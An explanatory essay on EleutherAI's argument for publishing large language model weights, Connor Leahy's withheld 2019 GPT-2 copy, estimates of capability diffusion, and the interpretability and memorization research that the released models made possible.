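# EleutherAI's case for releasing large language models, and Connor Leahy's later position on open models

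## From a withheld GPT-2 copy to EleutherAI, 2019 to 2020

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that began in July 2020 as a volunteer group on Discord, a chat platform. Its members built large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and released them for anyone to download. In 2021 they argued that releasing the models was good for AI safety because people outside the big companies could study them. Critics answered that it also spread the technology and sped up its development. Connor Leahy, the co-founder most associated with the argument, later founded Conjecture, a company that kept its work private by default, and then campaigned against the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A year before EleutherAI began, Leahy had trained his own language model and decided not to release it.

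### Language models, weights and access

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. It writes by adding each predicted word to the text and predicting again. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve its predictions. Anyone who holds the weights and has enough hardware can run, inspect and alter the model.

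Most users never have a copy of a model's weights. They send text to the developer's computers, usually for a fee, and get text back. The developer can log, filter or refuse what they send. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares this kind of access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes how outsiders can study a model with different kinds of access. With queries alone, an outsider can put test questions to the model and search by trial and error for inputs that make it misbehave. With the weights, the outsider can also read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The outsider can search for failures systematically using gradients, which show how a small change in the input or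 the weights would change the output. Fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples) sometimes brings out harmful abilities that ordinary questions miss. Casper and colleagues also described an arrangement in which outsiders run all of these methods on the developer's own machines but cannot copy the weights, so a company could in principle allow deep study of a model without publishing it. As of January 2024, though, they knew of no developer of a leading closed model that gave outside auditors this much access.

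An open-weight release means publishing the weights for anyone to download. People often call this "open source", though strictly that term also requires releasing the code and information about the training data. Access to the weights lets researchers study how a model works, but it also lets spammers retrain it. Nobody can take such a release back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that copies spread quickly, that no one can monitor their use centrally, and that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards. Users have already made thousands of variants for that purpose.

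That access matters to two research fields. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings through its weights and activations, so a paid text interface is rarely enough for them.

Scaling laws describe how language models improve predictably with more parameters, data and computing power. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) summarised the best-known one, in which performance follows a power law in the number of parameters and design details such as the ratio of width to depth matter little. Under this law, each doubling of the number of parameters cuts the model's prediction error by about the same small percentage. Anyone who believed this in 2020 had good reason to expect that enlarging a known design would improve it.

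Capability diffusion is the spread of the ability to build or use a given level of AI from its first developer to others. One measure of it is how far open-weight models trail frontier models, the most capable of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the lag at less than a year and shrinking, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) put it at only several months. GPT-2 provided an early measurement of this lag.

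### GPT-2 and the copy from Munich

OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, though a good sample usually took a few tries. OpenAI published a much smaller version but withheld the large model's weights, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the work. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

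Leahy was then an undergraduate in computer science at the Technical University of Munich. On 6 June, Leahy (2019) published a long essay on why he meant to release a copy of GPT-2 and a technical account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had trained a model of the same size for about a week, with interruptions, on a v3-512 TPU pod, a cluster of Google's machine-learning chips. He described the pod as more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. Google lent it to him for free through its TensorFlow Research Cloud programme, without a formal application. He estimated that he had spent around 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own on the project, and he had never used these chips or this type of model. He wrote that he would publish the weights on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

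A week later, on 13 June, he announced that he would withhold them. He had read every reply he received, many of them in favour of release, and had talked for about an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI. They told him more about the possible dangers and how much the company had debated its decision, but did not convince him. A conversation with Buck Shlegeris changed his mind. Shlegeris worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

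The argument Leahy took from that conversation was more about future models than GPT-2. He reasoned that someone will one day build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers need a settled habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then. Publishing first already helps people's careers and wins market share, and if the field also ridicules those who hold back, everyone will become less cautious. On this view, delaying release for further checks should be normal, even when the worry later proves mistaken. Leahy had softened on some points about GPT-2 itself, but he still stood by most of what he had written in favour of release.

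By then he also knew that his copy was poor. In a short *Addendum* from the same day, he compared its scores with the original's, with OpenAI's help. The scores measure perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means, roughly, that the model's uncertainty about the next word is the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely words. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, the copy scored 43.79 against GPT-2's 18.67. On the Penn Treebank, mostly newspaper text, it scored 202.29 against 36.51, and on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, 109.47 against 8.63. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the small version OpenAI had published in February. His first evaluation had made the copy look better than it was because of beginner's mistakes, such as letting test text leak into the training data. The copy was weak because of how he had trained it.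 OpenAI had not published every detail, so he had guessed at some and gathered his own web text. He had also used a different training algorithm because the usual one did not fit into the chips' memory.

Leahy told a reader that once he learned his GPT-2 copy barely worked, he felt he might as well release it, since most of the safety worry had gone. He still withheld it, a decision he called "mostly symbolic", to signal good-faith cooperation before somebody made a successful copy. The one practical risk he still saw was that others might use his weights as a head start and save computing power on a better copy. His account is decent evidence of what he believed about publication norms in 2019, but much weaker evidence of what he would have done with a model that matched the original.

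Although he withheld his copy, others soon released a full-size one. In August OpenAI published a version with 774 million parameters and reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet released a full-size model. Later that month two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released one with two colleagues. They had adapted the code of a similar model, Grover, and trained theirs on about $50,000 worth of computing time, again from Google's research programme. Its perplexities were close to those of OpenAI's model on most test sets. In *OpenGPT-2*, they gave two reasons for publishing: if two students with no experience of language modelling could do this, a great many others could too, and large models were the best tool available for countering machine-written text.

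OpenAI never published its training data, so the students built a substitute, OpenWebText, which spread even more widely. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported about 1.2 million downloads of it in February 2023 alone.

When half a dozen groups are able to publish, restraint lasts only until the least worried group goes ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. It matters for Leahy's argument because a norm of respecting other people's caution works only if everyone who could break it follows it, and in 2019 Leahy did but Brown did not.

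In November OpenAI published the full model, nine months after the announcement, and wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that OpenAI had watched public forums and found people discussing misuse, but no sign that they were writing the code for it. State-backed groups would have been much harder to spot. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had meanwhile fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies, which showed that misuse was possible. OpenAI's finding covers only unskilled misuse over nine months, for most of which the public had only the smaller versions, so it cannot settle whether the original fear was reasonable. Solaiman and colleagues also wrote that once OpenAI had described the model and released the smaller versions,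 motivated people could replicate the versions it withheld. In June 2024, Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* put the price of training a GPT-2-class model at around $20, a figure that fits the smallest version but not the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

### EleutherAI and its releases

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI offered outsiders access through a commercial interface but did not release the weights. According to EleutherAI's retrospective on its first year (EleutherAI, 2021), Leahy came across a paper that made training on that scale look almost feasible and suggested trying it on another programmer's Discord server. Someone replied that they should do it "unironically". Leahy still had access to Google's chips from his GPT-2 project. In July the group opened its own server as LibreAI, and it soon changed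 its name to EleutherAI, from the ancient Greek word for liberty. EleutherAI lists Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao as its founders.

Thirteen months earlier, Leahy had argued that researchers should respect each other's decisions to withhold work. He was now helping to copy a model whose weights OpenAI had chosen to keep, and this time he intended to publish the copy. In 2021 the group set out its reasons for publishing.

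Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, described the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields outside machine learning. The members wanted a model comparable to GPT-3 that the public could use and study, so that its dangers would not stay hidden. Anyone could join the server, and almost all the work took place in open channels.

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so the group had to assemble its own. *The Pile* (2021) describes the result, 825 gibibytes of English text from 22 sources, including academic papers, books, computer code and web pages. A day after that paper appeared, EleutherAI announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company. CoreWeave would lend the graphics processors to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would thank it prominently, make a smaller and cheaper version of the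 model, and publish the weights. Neither side paid the other. A worldwide shortage of processors delayed the plan, so the group trained its first models on Google's chips instead. It trained its last and largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on 96 graphics processors.

| Release | Date | Parameters | Share of GPT-3's 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (training text) | 31 December 2020; paper 1 January 2021 | none (a dataset) | – |
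| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion | 0.7% and 1.5% |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion | 3.4% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 11.4% |

Each of these models was the largest public English-language model of its type when it came out, not counting an 11-billion-parameter model that, according to Phang and colleagues, did worse than far smaller ones. GPT-J performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, but all of these models were much smaller than the full GPT-3. By the summer of 2021 EleutherAI had code that could handle 175 billion parameters and was waiting for hardware to run it on. Companies meanwhile built larger models, and when GPT-NeoX-20B appeared, Black and colleagues could already cite some with more than 500 billion parameters.

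## The 2021 argument for release

EleutherAI gave its reasons in a short blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*. Connor Leahy wrote it, though it is unsigned and mentions him in the third person. InfoQ's July 2021 report, *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J*, credits him, as does the reference list of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, and he later called the post his own. The post came out in June or the first week of July 2021, since it mentions Wudao 2.0, a Chinese model unveiled at the start of June, and EleutherAI cited it in its anniversary retrospective on 7 July.

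Leahy was defending both the small models EleutherAI had already released and its continuing plan to train and publish a model on the scale of GPT-3. The group was "by now quite certain" that doing so would be good for society on balance. Leahy argued that safety researchers need the weights of large models and that withholding those weights prevents very little harm.

### Why safety researchers would need the weights

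Leahy took seriously the possibility that the first transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, would be a scaled-up transformer. The transformer is the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and its relatives. Research on today's models is worth much more if future dangerous systems share that design, because the lessons may then carry over to them.

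Leahy argued that researchers needed large models in particular because interpretability work requires access to the weights and because some abilities worth studying appear only in bigger models. His example was few-shot learning, in which a model does a task better after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. In its anniversary post, EleutherAI added that companies have an incentive to play down risks and discourage outsiders from probing their products.

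The point about interpretability is hard to dispute, and relying on a paid interface limited even simple testing. Black and colleagues could not afford to run their few-shot tests on GPT-3, so they used what results they could get from other researchers. Their own measurements complicate the point about size, however. Five worked examples raised GPT-J's scores by 5.3 percentage points overall and GPT-NeoX-20B's by 6.0. Two models from Meta's FairSeq project, with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, gained only 0.5 and 1.8 points. The bigger model gained more in both families, but GPT-J gained almost three times as much as a FairSeq model twice its size. Black and colleagues suspected that the training text explained the difference, so a fairly small model with the right training data may be enough for some of this research.

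Leahy also argued that such models were safe enough to release. GPT-3 had existed for about a year without a malicious AI taking over, so he was confident that models of its size were "not world-endingly dangerous". But that year showed only how GPT-3 behaved behind OpenAI's interface. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model or add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. That record is therefore weak evidence about what altered copies could do, and no evidence about larger models. Leahy accepted this last point, writing that nobody knew when larger models would become dangerous.

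GPT-3's obvious weaknesses were better grounds for Leahy's confidence. In the tests that Black and colleagues reported, the full model answered only 34% of three-digit addition problems correctly when given no examples. Neither argument rules out smaller harms such as fraud and spam.

### Who could build a model anyway

Leahy argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper. Readers learned that the design was simple and that enlarging it worked, so anyone with enough money could build a similar model. "The only secret was that it was possible," he wrote. He noted that OpenAI itself estimated its lead at about six months at best. As evidence, he listed six models from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Huawei, the South Korean company Naver and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

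He gave no calculation for the 99%, and some examples on his list support the claim better than others. Nvidia and Microsoft had announced their models before the GPT-3 paper appeared, and both models were less than a tenth of GPT-3's size. The other four followed GPT-3 within about a year.

In 2019, Leahy knew that GPT-2 was possible and had plenty of computing power, but his copy was poor, partly because OpenAI had left out details. This suggests that he needed more than the "only secret", the knowledge that such a model was possible. OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-3, and Black and colleagues used the GPT-3 paper as their guide when they trained GPT-NeoX-20B, because searching for good training settings themselves was impractical. They estimated the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, from the values OpenAI had given for its models with 13 billion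 and 175 billion parameters. The published details helped them, as did knowing that scaling worked. That fits Leahy's view that the paper did most of the damage, but it also suggests that developers can slow others down by publishing less.

Leahy also argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build a GPT-3-sized model, almost anyone could. The volunteers had not built one, and even their later GPT-NeoX-20B was far smaller than GPT-3. A few months earlier, Leahy had told VentureBeat that the work was "very, very hard" and required "unreasonable amounts of computer hardware". The group had concluded that even with the chips Google had lent it, training a model of that size would take at least two years.

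Leahy also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm. If those actors can pay for their own models, withholding EleutherAI's protects nobody from them. But he did not show that the most dangerous actors are well funded. Governments that run propaganda campaigns have money, while fraudsters and small extremist groups often have little. A release changes much more for these groups, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Training GPT-NeoX-20B took 1,830 hours on 96 data-centre processors, but once the weights were public, anyone with two high-end gaming cards could run it. GPT-J developer Aran Komatsuzaki said in a Twitter exchange quoted by InfoQ that his model needed only a little more than 12 gigabytes of memory.

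The case for release depends on the same saving. Leahy wanted to help "low-resource researchers" who could never train a large model, but releasing the weights to them also meant releasing them to equally poor misusers. His argument works if poorly funded researchers do a lot of good with a model and poorly funded misusers do only a little harm. That was a reasonable assumption for GPT-J, but it becomes less reasonable as models improve, because a capable enough model could move a small group into the most dangerous 1%.

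### Obscurity and "Photoshop for text"

A common reason for withholding models was fear of machine-written disinformation. Leahy called withholding them security through obscurity, a computer security term for protecting a system by hiding how it works. Security engineers distrust this practice because attackers tend to find out anyway, while well-meaning outsiders cannot report flaws they cannot see. He thought the real weakness was in how society decides what to believe, which troll farms and recommendation algorithms were already exploiting. He described language models as a "Photoshop for text" and pointed out that nobody had dealt with doctored pictures by banning Photoshop or restricting research on image manipulation.

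The comparison with software security is loose. When someone publishes a flaw in a program, its maker can usually send out a fix, but nobody can do the same for readers' trust in text. Publishing a text generator immediately gives attackers a working tool and defenders a chance to study it. OpenAI had also already explained in broad terms how GPT-3 worked, and by keeping the weights it controlled who could use the model and how.

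In 2019, during the dispute over GPT-2, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* challenged the Photoshop comparison, arguing that a language model can produce fake text cheaply and in bulk, whereas a forger with Photoshop works on one picture at a time. Leahy countered that a propagandist would find a troll farm cheaper. But in the same interview with VentureBeat, he called the falling price of convincing digital content an "inevitable trend". If he was right about the trend, troll farms would soon lose their price advantage.

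In 2021 Leahy wrote that the scare over language models had many marks of "security theatre", since charging for access through an interface costs a large company almost nothing. He may have been right about the companies' motives. But he left out the argument that had changed his mind in 2019, Shlegeris's case for a habit of respecting other researchers' caution. He did not discuss how copying a withheld model would affect the habit he had wanted to build.

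### The quadrillion-parameter limit and the rule it implies

Leahy makes one exception in the post, which is that EleutherAI would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because no one could know what it might be able to do. That is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3. Nobody could train anything close to it in 2021, so as a ceiling the number was irrelevant. But Leahy meant it as an example. He was worried about a model without precedent, which could be far smaller.

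The post implies an informal rule that EleutherAI would release a model when others had already built comparable ones, experience had shown roughly how dangerous those were, and safety researchers needed the weights. All of the group's releases meet these conditions, some more easily than others.

GPT-Neo had at most 1.5% of GPT-3's parameters and was less than twice the size of GPT-2, whose weights were already public. It was the safest release but had the weakest research case, since researchers already had a model nearly as large. GPT-J, at 3.4%, was comparable to a smaller version of GPT-3. GPT-NeoX-20B, at 11%, had the best research case because no larger model of its kind had public weights. There was also plenty of precedent for a model of its size. Black and colleagues ranked it 13th in size among dense language models, which use all their parameters for every word.

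GPT-NeoX-20B was less far behind than its share of parameters suggests. Under the scaling laws, a model with a ninth of the parameters should be only moderately worse, and the scores that Black and colleagues reported mostly fit that prediction. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with no examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-J-6B | GPT-NeoX-20B | Full GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
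| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (most sensible continuation) | 51.8 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 21.6 | 68.0 | 58.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 8.8 | 9.9 | 34.2 |

GPT-NeoX-20B came within six points of GPT-3 on the first two tests and beat it at subtraction, but it was much weaker on knowledge and poor at longer sums. The rule would work better if it compared models' abilities rather than their parameter counts.

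The need for new releases can also disappear. In *The View from 30,000 Feet* (2023), EleutherAI explained that it had trained large models because researchers like its members needed hands-on access and had no other way to get it. It said that many more groups were releasing models by then, so it could concentrate on studying them.

The condition about precedent allows others to publish a larger model each time a company builds one like it and no disaster follows, so it sets no fixed limit on the size of released models. It also relies on someone having tested the company's model thoroughly, including in altered forms that only people with the weights can make.

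### The GPT-NeoX-20B paper

Black and colleagues called the public release the most important contribution of their 2022 paper and defended it at length in an appendix. Leahy, Leo Gao, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell wrote the part on alignment. The reasoning largely follows the post, but the paper treats faster progress in AI as a possible downside of release, whereas the post dealt mainly with misuse.

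The authors expected that downside to be small because the organisations pushing hardest for more capable AI already had stronger models and, in the authors' view, the most important knowledge was still that scaling worked. The first reason applies only to those organisations, since a start-up without its own model could save a great deal of work by building on GPT-NeoX-20B. The authors expected the release to benefit mainly people with less money and infrastructure, a group that includes small companies as well as safety researchers.

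EleutherAI also argued that the companies and governments rich enough to train large models are far more likely to do large-scale harm with one than "a random individual" is. Even if that is true, those organisations keep their models whether or not EleutherAI releases its own. The comparison with a random individual is also wrong, because a release reaches the most malicious individuals too.

"GPT-NeoX-20B: An Open-Source Autoregressive Language Model" (2022) was more specific about research uses than Leahy had been in 2021. It listed interpretability first. It also suggested using a language model's grasp of human values to judge the behaviour of other AI systems, making models write out their reasoning, prompting them to imitate agents with goals, and using them as assistants in alignment research. Interpretability research requires the model's weights, and training a model to act as a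 judge usually does too. Researchers could do much of the rest through a paid interface. The release also included copies of the model saved after every 1,000 training steps, which GPT-3's interface did not offer, so outsiders could study how the model's abilities developed.

To show that such benefits were real, EleutherAI cited seven works that earlier public models had made possible. One dates from 2020, before EleutherAI had released any model, and another examines datasets of images and text. The list supports openness in general more strongly than it supports EleutherAI's own releases.

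The paper also dropped the 99% figure and the Photoshop comparison, and said that its argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". It urged anyone thinking of releasing a powerful model to consider carefully what to release, how and when. Leahy was a co-author, so by early 2022 he had put his name to an explicitly conditional case for openness.

EleutherAI took that care with finished models. Later in 2022, Phang and colleagues acknowledged that the group could not scrutinize everything people discussed in its open channels as closely, and that it relied on community norms instead. By Leahy's reasoning, if most of the damage from GPT-3 came from people learning that it could be built, a new idea in a public chat may be a worse infohazard (true information whose spread could cause harm) than the weights of a model that others have already surpassed.

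## What release did for safety research and for capabilities

In the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, EleutherAI treated faster AI progress as a small downside of release, but some people who feared advanced AI thought it was the main one. Companies can build on a public model as easily as safety researchers can study it, and EleutherAI released its code and training text along with the weights.

### The diffusion objection

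Released weights save others the cost of training. Released code saves engineers months of work splitting a model across many processors, and a released dataset saves them from collecting and cleaning data. Ben Cottier, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, calls the combined effect a diffusion cascade, in which smaller models, tools and datasets help more groups reproduce a withheld model, even if it never leaks.

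People can also combine released parts in ways their makers did not foresee. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI published some image-generating models in July 2021 on the grounds that they could draw only the categories in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures. Within six days, a programmer known as RiversHaveWings had paired them with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a caption, and the combination could draw pictures from written descriptions.

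The objection applies to the people who gained experience at EleutherAI as well as to the files it released. Volunteers there learned skills that, by EleutherAI's own account, companies pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for. Ben Wang, who built GPT-J with Aran Komatsuzaki, joined OpenAI to work on language models. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of the members who had experience with image models.

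EleutherAI's releases also set a precedent. Its members helped the BigScience workshop, an international research project that published BLOOM, a model about the size of GPT-3. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B had gone from being the largest public language model to a three-way tie for sixth largest. It is hard to tell how much of this EleutherAI caused. Meta and BigScience both said they were reacting to the secrecy of the big companies, so they might have released their models anyway.

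At least one funder turned EleutherAI down for reasons like these. A participant in the published dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* recalled that Leahy had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on risks from AI. By this account, which comes from one side only, the fund told Leahy that EleutherAI mostly looked like capabilities research, but that the fund would gladly consider alignment research by some of the same people. Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder with similar concerns, later recommended $2.6 million over three years for EleutherAI's interpretability research. The two decisions are compatible, since neither funder wanted to pay for bigger models.

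### How much time publication saved

Cottier made the most careful attempt to measure these effects. In 2022 he spent about 500 hours on case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3, GPT-NeoX-20B, Meta's OPT-175B and BLOOM. He worked from public documents and consulted about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. He gave his estimates as 90% confidence intervals based on his own judgement rather than a statistical sample, and warned that many of them span a factor of ten.

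| What others published or withheld | Work affected | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training settings, published | GPT-NeoX-20B | 1 month saved | 0 to 3 months |
| Training code, not available | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months lost | 1 to 6 months |
| Large datasets and the code to process them, not available | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks lost | 1 to 10 weeks |
| Training code, not available | OPT-175B | 2 weeks lost | 1 to 6 weeks |
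| Weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM, released | Language models' performance on particular tasks | half a month gained | 0 to 2 months |

Cottier's longer write-up gives a different figure for the training settings, two weeks, with a range of zero to six weeks. He also estimated that publishing all such settings cuts the computing cost of copying a model of this kind by 8%, with a range of 1% to 20%.

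The figures for GPT-NeoX-20B measure how other people's publishing decisions helped or hindered EleutherAI. Cottier said less about how EleutherAI's own releases affected others. He thought Meta may have saved more than a week by using part of the Pile to train OPT-175B, but he was not sure. He was 90% confident that the public training code for GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM would speed up the leading developers' next models by a month at most, because they already had their own code. The half-month figure for released weights is for two models almost nine times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, and he gave no separate figure for EleutherAI's weights.

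If missing code delayed EleutherAI by two months, the code it published could save a similar group about as much time. So the releases probably helped groups trying to catch up more than they helped the leading companies. That still matters to people who worry about an AI race, since a company with more rivals close behind has less time for caution.

Cottier's findings fit Leahy's claim that the GPT-3 paper did most of the damage. Cottier concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers, and lacked only the insight that such models were useful and improved predictably with size. His best guess was that GPT-3 brought forward their work on scaling by six months, with a range of one to eighteen months. Six months is twelve times half a month, a much smaller ratio than Leahy's "more than 99%" implies, and the two figures measure different kinds of progress.

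The evidence is against Leahy's other premise, that almost anyone could build such a model. No one who set out to copy GPT-3 reported success until 23 months after its publication, and Cottier later accepted that the copy, OPT-175B, was very likely a good deal worse than the original. He was 85% confident that until OPT-175B appeared, only companies with more than $10 million in capital, or their partners, had built models of this class. Computing power was the main obstacle. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and OPT-175B's, on newer chips, $1.7 million.

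Using such a model is far easier, and Cottier thought that hundreds or thousands of people could run one on their own by late 2022. He estimated that running BLOOM for a day cost $240, enough for about 150 million words of English, compared with $4,000 for the same amount through OpenAI's interface. Withholding GPT-3's weights therefore kept many people from having a model they could run themselves for about two years, although it did little to slow OpenAI's main competitors.

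### An estimate in units of the GPT-3 paper

In 2022 an interviewer tried to quantify EleutherAI's overall impact, having talked with Leahy for three hours and with one of GPT-J's developers for hours more. The unit was the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper, so −1 means that much harm and +1 means an equal amount of good. For each effect, the interviewer gave a range meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value.

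| Effect | Range |
|---|---|
| The Pile | −0.4 to −0.1 |
| More interest in scaling among researchers | −0.1 to −0.025 |
| Possible later releases using the same infrastructure | −1 to −0.1 |
| GPT-J | −0.4 to 0.2 |
| More interest in alignment among machine-learning researchers | 0.2 to 1 |
| Four of five core members moving into alignment work | 0.25 to 1 |
| More interest in present-day AI methods among alignment researchers | 0.1 to 0.5 |
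| A place where both groups could talk | 0.35 to 0.8 |
| Total | −1 to 3.275 |

The interviewer concluded that EleutherAI had plausibly done more good than harm, but the positive total comes entirely from the last four effects, which concern people and add up to between 0.9 and 3.3. The first four rows add up to between −1.9 and −0.025, a range that is entirely negative. The Pile and GPT-J together come to between −0.8 and 0.1.

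The interviewer added all the lower ends to get −1 and all the upper ends to get 3.275, while admitting that probabilities do not work this way. Adding the ends would be correct only if all eight errors rose and fell together. If each range has an 80% chance of being right, each true value has perhaps a 10% chance of falling below its lower end. For the total to be −1, nearly every estimate would have to be too high at once. When errors are independent, some cancel out, so the 80% range for the total is much narrower. Treating each effect as an independent bell curve centred on the middle of its range gives a total between about 0.3 and 2.0.

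The narrower range looks better for EleutherAI, but it is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. Using the middle of each range, the first four effects subtract 0.96 and the four about people add 2.1, so the net benefit disappears if the interviewer overrated the effects about people by a little more than a factor of two. That could easily have happened. The row for a meeting place overlaps with the rows for the people who changed their minds there, and some of the core members might have taken up alignment research without EleutherAI. The list also has no row for members such as Wang who went on to build language models for companies.

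Most of these benefits do not depend on publishing weights either. EleutherAI believed that people joined its server because they could watch advanced research as it happened and talk to the people doing it. A group that trained models in the open but shared the results only with safety researchers might have recruited many of the same people, though it would have given the wider field much less to study.

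### Safety research on the released models

EleutherAI's executive director, Stella Biderman, told the US Senate's AI Insight Forum in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* that hundreds of researchers had used the group's models. She cited work on editing what models know and on how they memorize text. She also complained that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test their models' limits. Her count of users doesn't measure how many of them needed these particular models, since some studies could have used a smaller model or a paid interface.

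One study Biderman cited was *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022), in which David Bau's group investigated where a language model stores a fact such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They ran the model normally and saved its activations, then ran it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run while restoring one saved activation at a time, to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. Restoring activations in the middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name, had a strong effect.

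To check this, the researchers changed a fact by editing a single layer. Their method, ROME, treats the layer's weight matrix as a lookup table. Multiplying the matrix by a key that represents a subject returns a value that represents the model's stored information about it. ROME changes the matrix so that the chosen key returns a new value, while disturbing the other entries as little as possible. In 2,000 tests on GPT-J, the edited model gave the new, false fact a higher probability than the true one 99.9% of the time, and 99.1% of the time when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, it still gave the true answer the higher probability in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before the edit.

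An ordinary text interface would not have allowed this, because the method reads activations and rewrites weights. But a smaller model would have been enough for most of the work. Meng and colleagues ran their main experiments on OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and the results were nearly as good as those on GPT-J. The GPT-J experiments showed that the finding held in a model four times larger.

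The larger models mattered more in the follow-up. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) used GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B to test a method for changing thousands of facts at once. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J recalled 96.7% of the facts with the new method and 21.0% with ROME. GPT-J also helped to expose the limits of this research. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reported that as edits accumulate, they start to damage other facts stored in the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported surprising differences between locating a fact and editing it, which weakens the original inference from one to the other. GPT-2 remained in use as well. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing models' moral judgements, used GPT-2 XL for its main experiments and a larger Meta model only for a smaller additional one.

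The research on memorization depended on the Pile. Language models sometimes repeat private or copyrighted passages from their training text, and Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how often. They gave EleutherAI's models the beginning of a passage from the Pile and counted it as memorized if the model produced the next 50 tokens (about 25 words) exactly. They tested four model sizes, from 125 million parameters to GPT-J's 6 billion.

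Larger models memorized more. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages reproduced by about 19 percentage points, on a sample weighted towards passages that occur many times. To check whether the bigger models were just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on different text. It completed about 6% of them, against 40% for an EleutherAI model of similar size. Models also reproduced more passages when given longer prompts. GPT-J reproduced 33% after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

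"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" estimated that GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of the Pile, the dataset it was trained on. Earlier work on GPT-2, done without access to its training data, had found just 600 memorized examples, which proved only that the model had memorized at least 0.00000015% of that data.

The experiment only prompted the models, so a paid interface could have been enough if its owner had also published the training text and offered several sizes of the same model. A single small model could not have revealed the trend, but it was enough for other questions. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) used the 125-million-parameter version because its individual weights are easier to analyse. The public training data was harder to replace. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022)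 tested a defence on EleutherAI's models because the other models in the study had private training sets.

The research therefore conflicts directly with the diffusion objection. Rethink Priorities advised developers not to publish large new datasets, and suggested letting outsiders train models on the data without receiving a copy. Carlini and colleagues needed to search the text itself for repeated passages, so that arrangement would also have had to allow searches.

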